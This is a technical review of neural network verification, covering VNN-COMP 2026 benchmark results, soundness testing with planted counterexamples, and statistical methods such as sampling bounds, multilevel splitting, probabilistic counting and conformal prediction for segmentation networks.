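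By contrast, no tool proved robustness in a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, which asked 45 questions at five radii, while α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples. The networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power. The best of them classifies 96% of German signs correctly, but high accuracy on unaltered images did not make these networks robust. The lack of robust training may explain the result, but these networks also use a different kind of activation from the others.

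Some of the networks are also much smaller than the models they are named after. The transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation, which is harder to verify. The benchmark for the object detector YOLO replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties. Each property requires at least one predicted box to still identify the object, which is weaker than requiring all the boxes to stay correct.

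### VGG16 and other full-size models

VGG16, a 2014 network, is the only standard ImageNet classifier the contest uses at full size. The 18 proofs for it are the contest's strongest evidence that sound verification can handle a large network, but their value depends on how many pixels may change.

Ladner and colleagues state that the largest questions allow changes to all 150,528 input values. But the benchmark dates from 2022, and according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), its largest questions then covered just over 95,000 values. The proposer had left out changes to the whole image because they caused trouble for the program that reads the question files, and expected to fix this the following year. The 2026 benchmark still has "2022" in its name. Because the two descriptions differ, it is unclear how many of the 18 proofs,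 if any, cover every pixel.

The running times suggest that few of the questions are large. The tool that came second in the contest proved fifteen of them in about 35 seconds each. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved the same fifteen. α,β-CROWN also proved the other three, but each took between 17 and 19 minutes, so it would have solved only fifteen with a 15-minute limit. If any proof covers all or most of an image, it is probably one of those three.

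*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) already reported robustness proofs for full-size networks of this kind, VGG16 and the slightly deeper VGG19. The proofs took a reasonable time as long as the set of inputs was small, but larger sets are still hard to verify.

The contest has no full-size language model. The closest benchmark is safeNLP, which classifies sentences. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. One version detects questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other detects medical queries. For each sentence, the proposers generated many variants with the same meaning, from spelling errors to complete rewordings, and took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all.

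The verifier checks the small network over this box and never analyses Sentence-BERT. A proof covers the listed variants and any other sentence that Sentence-BERT maps into the box. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence. This matters because α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties and proved the other 418.

### A simple baseline

SuperSimple, the entrant without branch and bound, settled 46% of the questions in the main track (1,551). Kaulen entered it partly to see how much an ordinary user could achieve with simple methods and modest hardware.

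Most of the tool's success came from its attack. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On CIFAR-100 it found all 33 known counterexamples but proved nothing, partly because the proposers had filtered out the images that CROWN can verify. Branch and bound is therefore needed mainly for proofs, although ordinary images need it less often than the contest results suggest.

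The baseline also shows which benchmarks have become too easy. On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 questions, more than most of the elaborate tools. That benchmark can hardly measure further progress in verification.

### A verifier written with Claude Code

A new tool called vibecheck was the runner-up in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they directed a language model to write the program instead of writing it by hand.

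Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. Vibecheck was often slower, but the contest gives no bonus for speed. On the YOLO questions, it usually took between 20 seconds and two and a half minutes, while α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds.

Most of vibecheck's methods were already in the literature, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN. Its developers describe only its branch-and-bound solver for GPUs as "maybe new". The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI can quickly build a competitive verifier than that it can invent better verification methods. The error-free record on more than 3,000 answers is also evidence that the tool is sound, though it doesn't prove that the code is correct. Bak helps organise the contest, as do developers of several other entrants,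 but the results and scoring scripts are public.

### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Because some inputs were counterexamples on one machine but not on another, the organisers of the 2025 contest calculated two sets of results, one that accepted only exact violations and one that allowed a small tolerance (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). The choice affected only the order of NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place.

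Tolerance can still change the question being answered. The two-input network from the earlier sections, with margin 1 − A − B, has its nearest counterexample at a radius of 0.5, so a verifier can prove that a neighbourhood of radius 0.49999 contains none. But if the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the neighbourhood, another tool can submit x₁ = 0.50005, where the margin is negative. Both tools would then receive points for contradictory answers, although only the proof is right.

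The 2026 rules prevent this by requiring every submitted input to lie exactly within the region. The 10⁻⁴ tolerance applies only to the outputs. In the example, the lowest margin within the neighbourhood is 0.00002, which is within this tolerance of zero. A tool that submitted the input with that margin would receive full points, and so would the tool with the proof.

This seems to have happened in the contest. In an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 plus 17 is 51, at least one question has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample. None of the three tools received a penalty, so the counterexample presumably counted only because of the tolerance.

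The software that the organisers use for these checks also rounds its arithmetic, so its answer may be wrong in borderline cases. Rounding can affect proofs too. PyRAT's developers, for example, state that its bounds allow for rounding errors on a CPU, but they make no such statement about GPUs. These errors matter little when the margin is well above zero.

### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench, introduced by Zhou and colleagues, uses planted counterexamples to test whether verifiers prove false statements. The 2026 version has 60 questions and uses larger networks than the original, with about 12,000 inputs and up to 1.7 million parameters. Some of the questions have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

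| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's attack missed all 45 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, although it did well on most other benchmarks. How often an attack succeeds thus depends heavily on how the network was made, and its success on ordinary networks is weak evidence of how it will do on one built to deceive it. CORA found no counterexamples either, but it gave no wrong results. It proved the 14 properties that other tools proved and left the rest open, as a sound verifier should when it can't find an answer.

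The published table does not show whether a penalty was for a false proof or for a counterexample that failed the check. α,β-CROWN received its one penalty on a question for which no tool had a valid counterexample. Under the rules, a proof could not have been penalised there, so the tool most likely submitted a counterexample that failed the check. Without this penalty, it would have come first on a benchmark that its own developers had proposed. All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties fell on questions for which other tools had valid counterexamples, so they could be for either error.

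Tests of this kind can expose an unsound verifier but cannot establish that one is sound. Unlike a counterexample, a bare verdict of "proved" requires trust in the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to supply, with each such verdict, a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

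## Estimating the share of failing inputs by sampling

Exact verifiers need a description of every layer, whereas a sampling method only draws random inputs from the region, runs the network on them and counts the failures. It therefore works on networks of any size with any activation function. It gives an upper bound on the probability that a random input from the region fails, but doesn't prove that no counterexample exists.

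### A run without failures

If the violation probability is p, one random input passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Once (1 − p)^n is at most α, a network that fails with probability p or more would pass the whole run with probability at most α. A tester who sees no failures can therefore exclude p at confidence 1 − α. The number of samples this takes is

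n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Excluding a violation probability of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 2,995 samples. Excluding 0.000001 at 99% takes about 4.6 million.

The formula does not include the input dimension, the number of ReLUs or the radius, so the same 2,995 samples are enough for a network with five inputs or one with 150,528. The ImageNet classifiers that Baluta and colleagues tested averaged 0.003 seconds per sample. At that speed, the 2,995-sample run would take nine seconds and the longer one nearly four hours.

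The two-input network from the earlier sections, with margin 1 − A − B, is robust around (0, 0) at radius 0.499. At radius 0.501 it fails on a strip along the right edge that covers about 0.1% of the neighbourhood. An exact verifier easily distinguishes the two cases. A run of 2,995 random inputs always passes at the smaller radius, but also passes about one time in twenty at the larger one.

The confidence holds only if the tester fixes the number of samples in advance. At a violation probability of 0.001, a tester who discards every run with a failure and starts again has a 64% chance of getting at least one run without failures in twenty attempts. A claim about many data points also needs more samples per point, because each point adds a chance of error. To make the claim for 100 images together at 95% confidence, a tester can limit the chance of error to 0.05% per image, which takes 7,598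 samples per image instead of 2,995.

### Observed failures and early stopping

When some samples fail, the tester can use a Clopper–Pearson interval for p, the share of failing inputs. For k failures in n samples, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability α/2. Its lower end is the value at which k or more would have that probability. The interval contains p with probability at least 1 − α, whatever p is. Three failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from 0.00006 to 0.00088. With so few failures, the upper end is about 14 times the lower one. Reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about 100 failures, or about 100/p samples.

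Fixing the number of samples in advance wastes samples when the answer is clear early on. The tool PROVERO, described in the first section, decides whether the share of failing inputs is at most θ or above θ + η, with an error probability of δ. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, estimating the share directly would take over 55 million samples, or more than 1,000 GPU hours on a 152-layer network. If the true share is 0.3, PROVERO decides that it is above θ + η after 4,246 samples.

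PROVERO does this by trying easier tests first. Each test distinguishes between two possible shares of failing inputs, and the further apart they are, the fewer samples it needs. The first test separates 0 from θ, which takes about 150 samples in this example. If all of them pass, the answer is "yes". Otherwise PROVERO separates θ + η from 1, where the answer could be "no". If neither test gives an answer, it halves both gaps and repeats. The last test, between θ and θ + η, takes more than seven million samples, but it is needed only when the share is very close to the threshold. PROVERO divides δ equally among the tests, so stopping early does not weaken the guarantee.

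For VGG16, with θ and η both 0.001, PROVERO used about 658,000 samples on average. Drawing 2,301 samples and finding no failures would be enough to rule out a share of 0.002 at the same 99% confidence. But a network whose share is exactly 0.001 would fail this simpler test nine times out of ten, whereas PROVERO has to pass such a network with probability 99%.

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks and five ImageNet classifiers. It gave a definite answer on more than 95% of the MNIST questions and more than 98% of the ImageNet ones. ERAN, a sound verifier, was inconclusive on over half of the MNIST inputs at L∞ radii above 0.05 and timed out on every ImageNet network. However, the ImageNet questions were not very demanding, because their largest L2 radius was 14/255. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, random noise of that length changes each of the 150,528 values by about 0.04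 of one brightness step (1/255). Few classifiers would fail often under such noise.

### What a linear classifier shows

Take a classifier with a flat decision boundary at distance R/10 from the data point, and add Gaussian noise with typical length R. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change of length R/10, whatever the input dimension. Random noise spreads its length over all d dimensions, and only the part that points towards the boundary matters. That part has standard deviation R/√d, so the noise crosses the boundary with probability

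P(Z > √d/10), where Z is a standard normal variable.

| Input dimension | Change an attacker needs | Probability that noise crosses | Average number of samples per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | R/10 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 784 | R/10 | 0.0026 | 390 |
| 3,072 | R/10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 67 million |
| 150,528 | R/10 | 10⁻³²⁹ | 10³²⁹ |

With 3,072 inputs, a run of 4.6 million samples would pass without a failure 93% of the time. The tester would correctly report a violation probability below one in a million, even though a change one tenth as long as the noise is enough to fool the classifier. With 150,528 inputs, sampling will never find a failure. The bound takes the same number of samples in any dimension, but a given violation probability implies much less protection as the dimension grows.

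For a linear classifier, a tester could convert the probability back into a distance. A violation probability of at most one in a million places the boundary at least 4.75 R/√d away. The conversion fails when the boundary is curved, because a narrow spike of failing inputs can come very close to the data point while taking up almost no volume. (Randomised smoothing obtains a distance after all, but for a different classifier.)

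### Multilevel splitting

If a share p of inputs fail, plain sampling needs about 1/p samples to find one failure. Webb and colleagues detect much rarer failures with multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 work on particle transmission that breaks one rare event into a sequence of common ones. With uniform noise, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw N inputs from the region and compute their margins.
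2. Find the level that the lowest tenth of the margins fall below, and discard all the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new inputs, and stop when at least a tenth of them have a margin of zero or less.

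Each completed level contributes a factor of 0.1. If eight levels are complete and 30% of the last set of inputs fail, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁹. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, this takes about 80 million network runs. Plain sampling would need 33 billion runs to collect 100 failures. The number of runs grows with the number of zeros in the probability p rather than with 1/p.

If the network is robust, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and return an estimate of zero. In one experiment that minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

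They first tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already settled its 500 properties, 172 of which have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per run, while splitting took three seconds.

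On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input dimensions as MNIST images, and splitting needed more random steps per level on them to reach similar accuracy. Higher input dimension therefore still slows the method in practice, because random steps take longer to explore a larger space. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, taking five to fifteen minutes per estimate.

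Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to be robust at radius 0.1. The typical violation probability at radius 0.2 fell during training, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method they compared against ran out of memory at both larger radii.

The estimate is unbiased if the margin varies continuously and the inputs at every level are perfect random draws from the part of the region below that level. In practice, random walks only approximate such draws. Comparisons with plain sampling suggest that the error is small down to probabilities of roughly one in a million or less, but there is no comparable check on an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A positive estimate comes with actual counterexamples, so it refutes robustness. An estimate of zero has no stated confidence, as Baluta and colleagues point out. Splitting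 would probably do badly on the planted counterexamples of SoundnessBench because it follows low margins, much as a gradient attack does. If the margin stays high right up to a small failing pocket, the surviving inputs gather elsewhere.

### Importance sampling

Another way to reach rare failures is to sample mostly where they occur and then correct for the bias. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q instead of the original distribution D. Each failing input x gets the weight D(x)/q(x), every other input gets zero, and the average weight over all samples estimates the violation probability under D.

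In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, the tester can shift the centre of the noise to the nearest point on the boundary, so that half the samples fail. A thousand samples then estimate the probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ with a standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about ten billion for the same precision. But the tester has to know where the boundary is. A badly placed q can miss most of the failures, or give nearly all the weight to a handful of samples. Webb and colleagues avoided the method because it scales poorly with dimension.

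Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose using a verifier to narrow down where to sample. They want two inputs that are drawn from the real-world distribution and are no more than δ apart to give, with probability at least 1 − ε, outputs at most k times as far apart as the inputs. The algorithm places two copies of the network side by side and works backwards from the violating outputs using abstract interpretation, a general technique for enclosing all of a program's possible behaviours in simpler shapes. This produces polyhedra that together contain every violating pair, so all other pairs are safe and need no samples. The algorithm then samples inside each polyhedron, discards pairs that are too far apart, weights the violations by their probability and adds up the results.

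The algorithm requires a known input distribution, a network made of ReLUs and similar pieces, and numerical outputs instead of bare labels. As written, it compares its estimate directly with ε and computes no confidence interval, so a positive answer is not yet a statistical guarantee. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues note that the 2019 paper did not implement the algorithm, and that the number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of outputs.

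The follow-up replaces the polyhedra with boxes in the 100-dimensional input space of an image generator. For each box, the program PROLIP computes the box's probability and an upper limit on how fast the classifier's outputs can change there. For an MNIST classifier, these limits were between 11 and 115. For a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, they were above 5 × 10¹⁴, far too high to prove anything useful.

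### Probability bounds from a verifier

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, obtain a limit on the violation probability without drawing any samples. They start from the linear bound that a verifier such as CROWN computes for a neighbourhood of radius r around x₀:

m(x) ≥ μ + a·(x − x₀).

Here μ is the bound's value at the centre and a is a list of weights, one per input. For a worst-case proof in the L∞ norm, μ has to exceed r‖a‖₁, the most that the second term can subtract. Random noise seldom subtracts that much. If the noise on each input is independent, symmetric and never larger than r, Hoeffding's inequality gives

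violation probability ≤ exp(−μ²/(2r²‖a‖₂²)).

For a limit of 0.01% on the share of failing inputs, μ only has to reach 4.3 r‖a‖₂. When all the weights have the same size, ‖a‖₁ is √d times ‖a‖₂, so this threshold is 6.5 times lower than the worst-case threshold for d = 784 and 13 times lower for d = 3,072.

The measured gains were much smaller. The table gives the largest radii Weng and colleagues could certify for ReLU networks, averaged over ten images.

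| Network | Worst case (CROWN) | Violation probability ≤ 0.01% | Violation probability ≤ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

The last two columns are almost identical, although a limit of 95% guarantees almost nothing. The linear bound, rather than the probability limit, therefore stops the radius from growing. This bound has to hold throughout the neighbourhood, and it loosens as more units become unstable, until μ reaches zero. In the two-input network at radius 0.4, the bound is 0.2 − x₁. It is positive on 75% of the neighbourhood, so under uniform noise it guarantees a violation probability of at most 25%, although the true value is zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives a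 weaker limit of 88%.

The 99.99% behind the third column is the probability that the noise leaves the label unchanged, although Weng and colleagues call it a confidence. The corresponding 0.01% limit on the probability of a change is certain, given the assumptions about the noise. It applies to one wrong label at a time, so for all nine wrong digits together it rises to 0.09%.

Their results for Gaussian noise are approximate, because the noise can leave the neighbourhood in which the linear bound holds. They limit the noise's standard deviation to a third of the neighbourhood's radius, so the change to any one input stays inside 99.7% of the time. At that limit, if the noise is independent across 784 inputs, all the changes stay inside only about 12% of the time.

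Splitting can tighten such bounds, as it does in exact verification. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the inputs to ReLUs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that an earlier method, which splits the region itself, needs exponentially more computation as the dimension grows. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) follows the whole probability distribution through the layers, but its examples are mostly low-dimensional.

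### Counting the unsafe volume

An exact verifier can also compute the violation probability under uniform noise, which is the share of the region that fails. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that uses the verifier to check whether any input in the region fails and whether any passes. If none fails, the failing share is zero, and if none passes, it is one. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half.

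*The #DNN-Verification Problem: Counting Unsafe Inputs for Deep Neural Networks* proves that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete when inputs have finite precision. This makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, whereas ordinary verification corresponds to finding one. The paper's approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly samples some failing inputs, cuts the region at their median along one coordinate and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, it counts the failures in the remaining piece exactly, which takes a fraction of a second, and multiplies that number by 2^s to estimate the total.

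Uneven cuts make a single estimate unreliable, but the random choice of side makes it correct on average. The program divides each of t estimates by 2^β and returns the lowest result. By Markov's inequality, the chance that one reduced estimate is above the true value is at most 2^−β, so the chance that all t are above it is at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that bound is 0.8%. A second round that counts the passing inputs gives an upper limit in the same way.

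| Network | Exact count | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.78%, in 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| 5 inputs | none after 24 hours | 48.6% to 52.2% | 124 minutes |
| 10 inputs | none after 24 hours | 74.3% to 77.2% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | none after 24 hours | 2.4% to 5.2% | 240 minutes |

The guaranteed confidence for each of these intervals as a whole is 98.4%. Marzari and colleagues give it as at least 99%, which holds for each end separately, but the chances of error at the two ends can add up.

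Plain sampling would do better on all four networks. Ten thousand uniform samples would give 99% intervals between about 1 and 2.6 percentage points wide, narrower than any in the table. Networks this small can process that many samples in about a second. Counting is more useful when the user wants to know where the failures are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents ε-ProVe, which divides the input space into boxes, keeps those it finds completely safe and leaves out any still undecided at a chosen precision. A controller could use the list of safe boxes to detect when it has left the safe area.

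### The choice of distribution

The linear classifier shows how much the distribution can matter. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs with equal weights, so it responds only to overall brightness. With independent Gaussian noise on each value, the crossing probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, as before. If every value instead shifts by the same random amount, with the same standard deviation, the crossing probability rises to 0.46. Each value on its own varies as before, but the changes no longer cancel out. A change in lighting is much more like the second kind of noise than the first.

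Uniform sampling from a high-dimensional neighbourhood also mostly picks points at nearly the same distance from the centre. For an L2 neighbourhood in 3,072 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.023% of the radius. Almost all the samples therefore test changes close to the maximum size.

Mangal, Nori and Orso propose using the distribution of real inputs, or a standard distribution where the real one is unknown. The follow-up paper uses an image generator to supply the distribution. Either choice can be reasonable, but the guarantee then applies to the modeled disturbances, and only comparing them with recorded disturbances can show whether the model is realistic.

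### Averages and adversaries

Webb and colleagues accept the objection from the first section that an attacker will choose the worst input. They add that counterexamples can form a set of probability zero, which no amount of sampling would find.

Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that the worst-case definition is too strict when there is no adversary, because it counts a very unlikely input as heavily as a common one. They also consider it too weak, because it covers only neighbourhoods of chosen data points. A violation probability for one neighbourhood has the same limitation. Their own property avoids it by drawing both inputs from the whole distribution.

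Baluta and colleagues argue that average-case robustness indicates worst-case robustness. For each image, they searched for the largest radius at which PROVERO certifies a failing share below 0.001, and compared it with the distance at which an attack succeeds. The correlation averaged 0.86 across networks for one attack and 0.84 for another, but fell as low as 0.58 and 0.39 on individual networks. They suggest using this radius to compare the robustness of different networks. The correlations are only indirect evidence for that use, because they were computed across images within each network.

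The linear classifier suggests why the two measures give similar rankings but different values. With Gaussian noise, the typical noise length at which 0.1% of samples fail is √d/3.09 times the distance to the boundary. That factor is 9 for an MNIST digit and 126 for an ImageNet photograph. Treating a sampled radius as a measure of protection against attack would therefore overstate that protection by a larger factor as the input dimension grows.

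### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate averages for a different reason. An output that is extremely rare on ordinary inputs can become common when the inputs change, especially if someone changes them on purpose. If developers could estimate the output's probability accurately, they could train a model to lower that probability even without an input that triggers the output.

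Wu and Hilton's experiments use transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs are random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that such models read, drawn from eight distributions such as hexadecimal characters or English words. The task is to estimate how often the model ranks a particular token as most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton found the reference values by running 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could make only 65,536 model calls. If plain sampling never finds the target token ranked first in that many calls, it rules out only probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, so it cannot distinguish any of the targets from zero.

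Two of their methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of individual tokens that tend to favour the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, using gradients to replace one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. Both depend on finding inputs that produce the target.

A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, needs no such input. It records the model's final internal activations on random inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 real activations would give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that produce the target. The method treats the two parts as independent, but its construction only makes them uncorrelated.

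Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from activations, and both did better than plain sampling. The comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of all the methods, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities before scoring them. They did this because many of the methods returned zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. Someone working with a new model would not have those probabilities. The reference values are also uncertain for rare tokens. A token that appeared four times in 4.3 billion inputs has a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.25 to 2.4 per billion.

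*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a scoring rule that stays finite for estimates of zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It also applies multilevel splitting, fitting a distribution to the model's activations and then moving samples through it level by level towards the target token. This avoids searching for a triggering input or assuming independence, but it gives the probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the true one.

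The ranking depended on the scoring rule. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting scored better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could score better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method provides a confidence interval that covers errors in its own assumptions, so the estimates carry no statistical guarantee. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a single next token is a much simpler event than a harmful answer.

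The zero-failure bound applies to language models of any size. If 4.6 million prompts, drawn independently from a stated distribution, produce no harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers is below one in a million at 99% confidence. A service that answers a billion such prompts a day could still give almost a thousand harmful answers daily. If whoever judges the answers misses half the harmful ones, the bound doubles to two in a million. The bound does not apply to prompts written to defeat the model's safeguards, because they come from a different distribution.

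## Bounding outputs from samples, and where exact verifiers disagreed

Counting failures checks one yes-or-no property of a network's output. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so there can be hundreds of thousands of such properties to check. Conformal prediction handles them together by building a set that contains most of the network's outputs for inputs in the region. Any property that holds throughout the set holds for most of those inputs.

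### From samples to an output set

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a first batch of inputs from the region, run the network on them, and fit a rough set, such as a box, around the outputs.
2. Draw m further inputs from a stated distribution. Give each output a score for how far out it lies relative to the rough set.
3. Sort the scores and choose a rank ℓ, such as the largest or second largest.
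4. Enlarge or shrink the set until it contains exactly the outputs that score no higher than the chosen one.

For the two-input network from the earlier sections, with margin 1 − A − B and radius 0.4, suppose the first batch has a mean margin of 0.73 and a largest deviation of 0.50. The rough set then runs from 0.23 to 1.23. A held-out sample with a margin of 0.22 deviates by 0.51 and scores 0.51/0.50 = 1.02. If this is the chosen score, the set grows by 2% and runs from 0.22 to 1.24. The whole set is above zero, so the network passes. The set extends past 1, the largest possible margin, because it is symmetric about the mean. The held-out samples must be separate from the first batch because the rough set always contains the samples used to build it.

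The guarantee has two parts, coverage and confidence. In this section, coverage is the probability that a new random input gives an output inside the set. Confidence is the probability that the procedure produces a set whose coverage is at least the guaranteed level, 1 − ε.

To calculate the confidence, let q be the score that a new sample exceeds with probability ε. Coverage falls short only if the chosen score is below q, which means that at most m − ℓ of the held-out scores exceed q. Each does so with probability ε, so the chance of falling short is

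Σ C(m, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(m−j), summed over j from 0 to m − ℓ.

If ℓ = m, only the first term remains and the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. This is the zero-failure formula with "exceeds q" in place of "fails". For 8,000 samples and 99.9% coverage, using the largest score gives a confidence of 99.97%, and using the second largest gives 99.70%. The second largest gives slightly less confidence, but it prevents a single outlier from inflating the set.

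Conformal prediction often comes with a simpler guarantee that coverage, averaged over all possible draws of the held-out samples, is at least ℓ/(m + 1). Coverage can still be lower than this on an unlucky draw, so the two-part version is more useful for safety.

For a single robustness question, the output set has no advantage over counting. If the property holds throughout the set, at most m − ℓ of the held-out samples violate it, so counting the violations gives the same guarantee. Counting can also give a guarantee when the set does not, because the set may contain bad outputs that the network never produces. The set is worth building when there are many questions, or when the questions come after the sampling.

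### Segmentation networks

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues built such sets for networks with up to 8.3 million outputs. Each set gives an interval for each label's score at each pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the interval for its original label lies wholly above the others, non-robust if another label's interval does, and unknown if the top intervals overlap.

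| Images and network | Input values | Output values | Parameters | Held-out samples | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, UNet1 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans, UNet2 | 92,416 | 92,416 | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid), BiSeNet | 2,073,600 | 8,294,400 | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
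| Street scenes (Cityscapes), HRNetV2 | 6,291,456 | 2,490,368 | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The stated confidence is 99.7% in every row, although the formula gives 99.9% for the last one. This confidence applies to each image separately, so across the 200 test images in each experiment, the expected number of false guarantees may be as high as 0.6.

A Cityscapes photograph has 42 times as many input values as an ImageNet one. The running time depends mainly on the number of samples and how long the network takes per image, and barely on the radius or the number of altered pixels. On the same machine, by contrast, α,β-CROWN and the sound methods of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, ran out of memory on the first three networks.

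The simplest version, from an earlier paper by the same group, uses a box. Each sample's score is its largest deviation over all outputs, with each deviation measured relative to the range seen in the first batch, so one number per sample covers every pixel. Separate guarantees for the 691,200 pixels of a CamVid image would be far weaker in combination, because their chances of error can add up. However, if one of the 8.3 million outputs reaches 1.5 times its earlier range, and that sample sets the threshold, all 8.3 million intervals become 50% wider.

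The earlier paper reduced this looseness with a surrogate, a small ReLU network trained to imitate the large one. NNV computed every output the surrogate could produce, and conformal prediction then bounded only the difference between the two networks. This worked when few pixels could change, but with more, training the surrogate became infeasible and NNV ran out of memory.

The 2025 method replaces the surrogate with what Hashemi and colleagues call a clipping block. They keep about 4,000 outputs from the first batch and form their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those outputs. For each held-out output, a linear program finds the closest point in the hull, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Conformal prediction bounds these differences, and the final set is the hull expanded by that bound. Outputs with millions of coordinates would make the linear program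 too slow, so they first compress the outputs to a few directions in which they vary most. The differences then include the compression error.

To measure how tight the intervals were, they drew a million further samples for one CamVid image in which 41,472 bright pixels could darken. In total, the observed ranges were 53% as wide as the computed intervals. Only about three outputs in a million fell outside the intervals, although the guarantee allows one in a thousand.

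That is less than expected, since on average about 250 new samples in a million should exceed a threshold set at the second largest of 8,000 scores. The likely reason is that the pixel check uses only the interval for each output and discards the shape of the hull, so a sample's outputs can lie well outside the hull and still be inside every interval. In a test with only two outputs, where the hull kept its shape, 12 samples in a million fell outside, close to the 15 or so expected from the rank.

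Discarding the shape also creates unknown pixels. If one label's score ranges from 2 to 4 and another's is always 1 lower, the intervals overlap and the pixel is marked unknown, even though the first label always scores higher.

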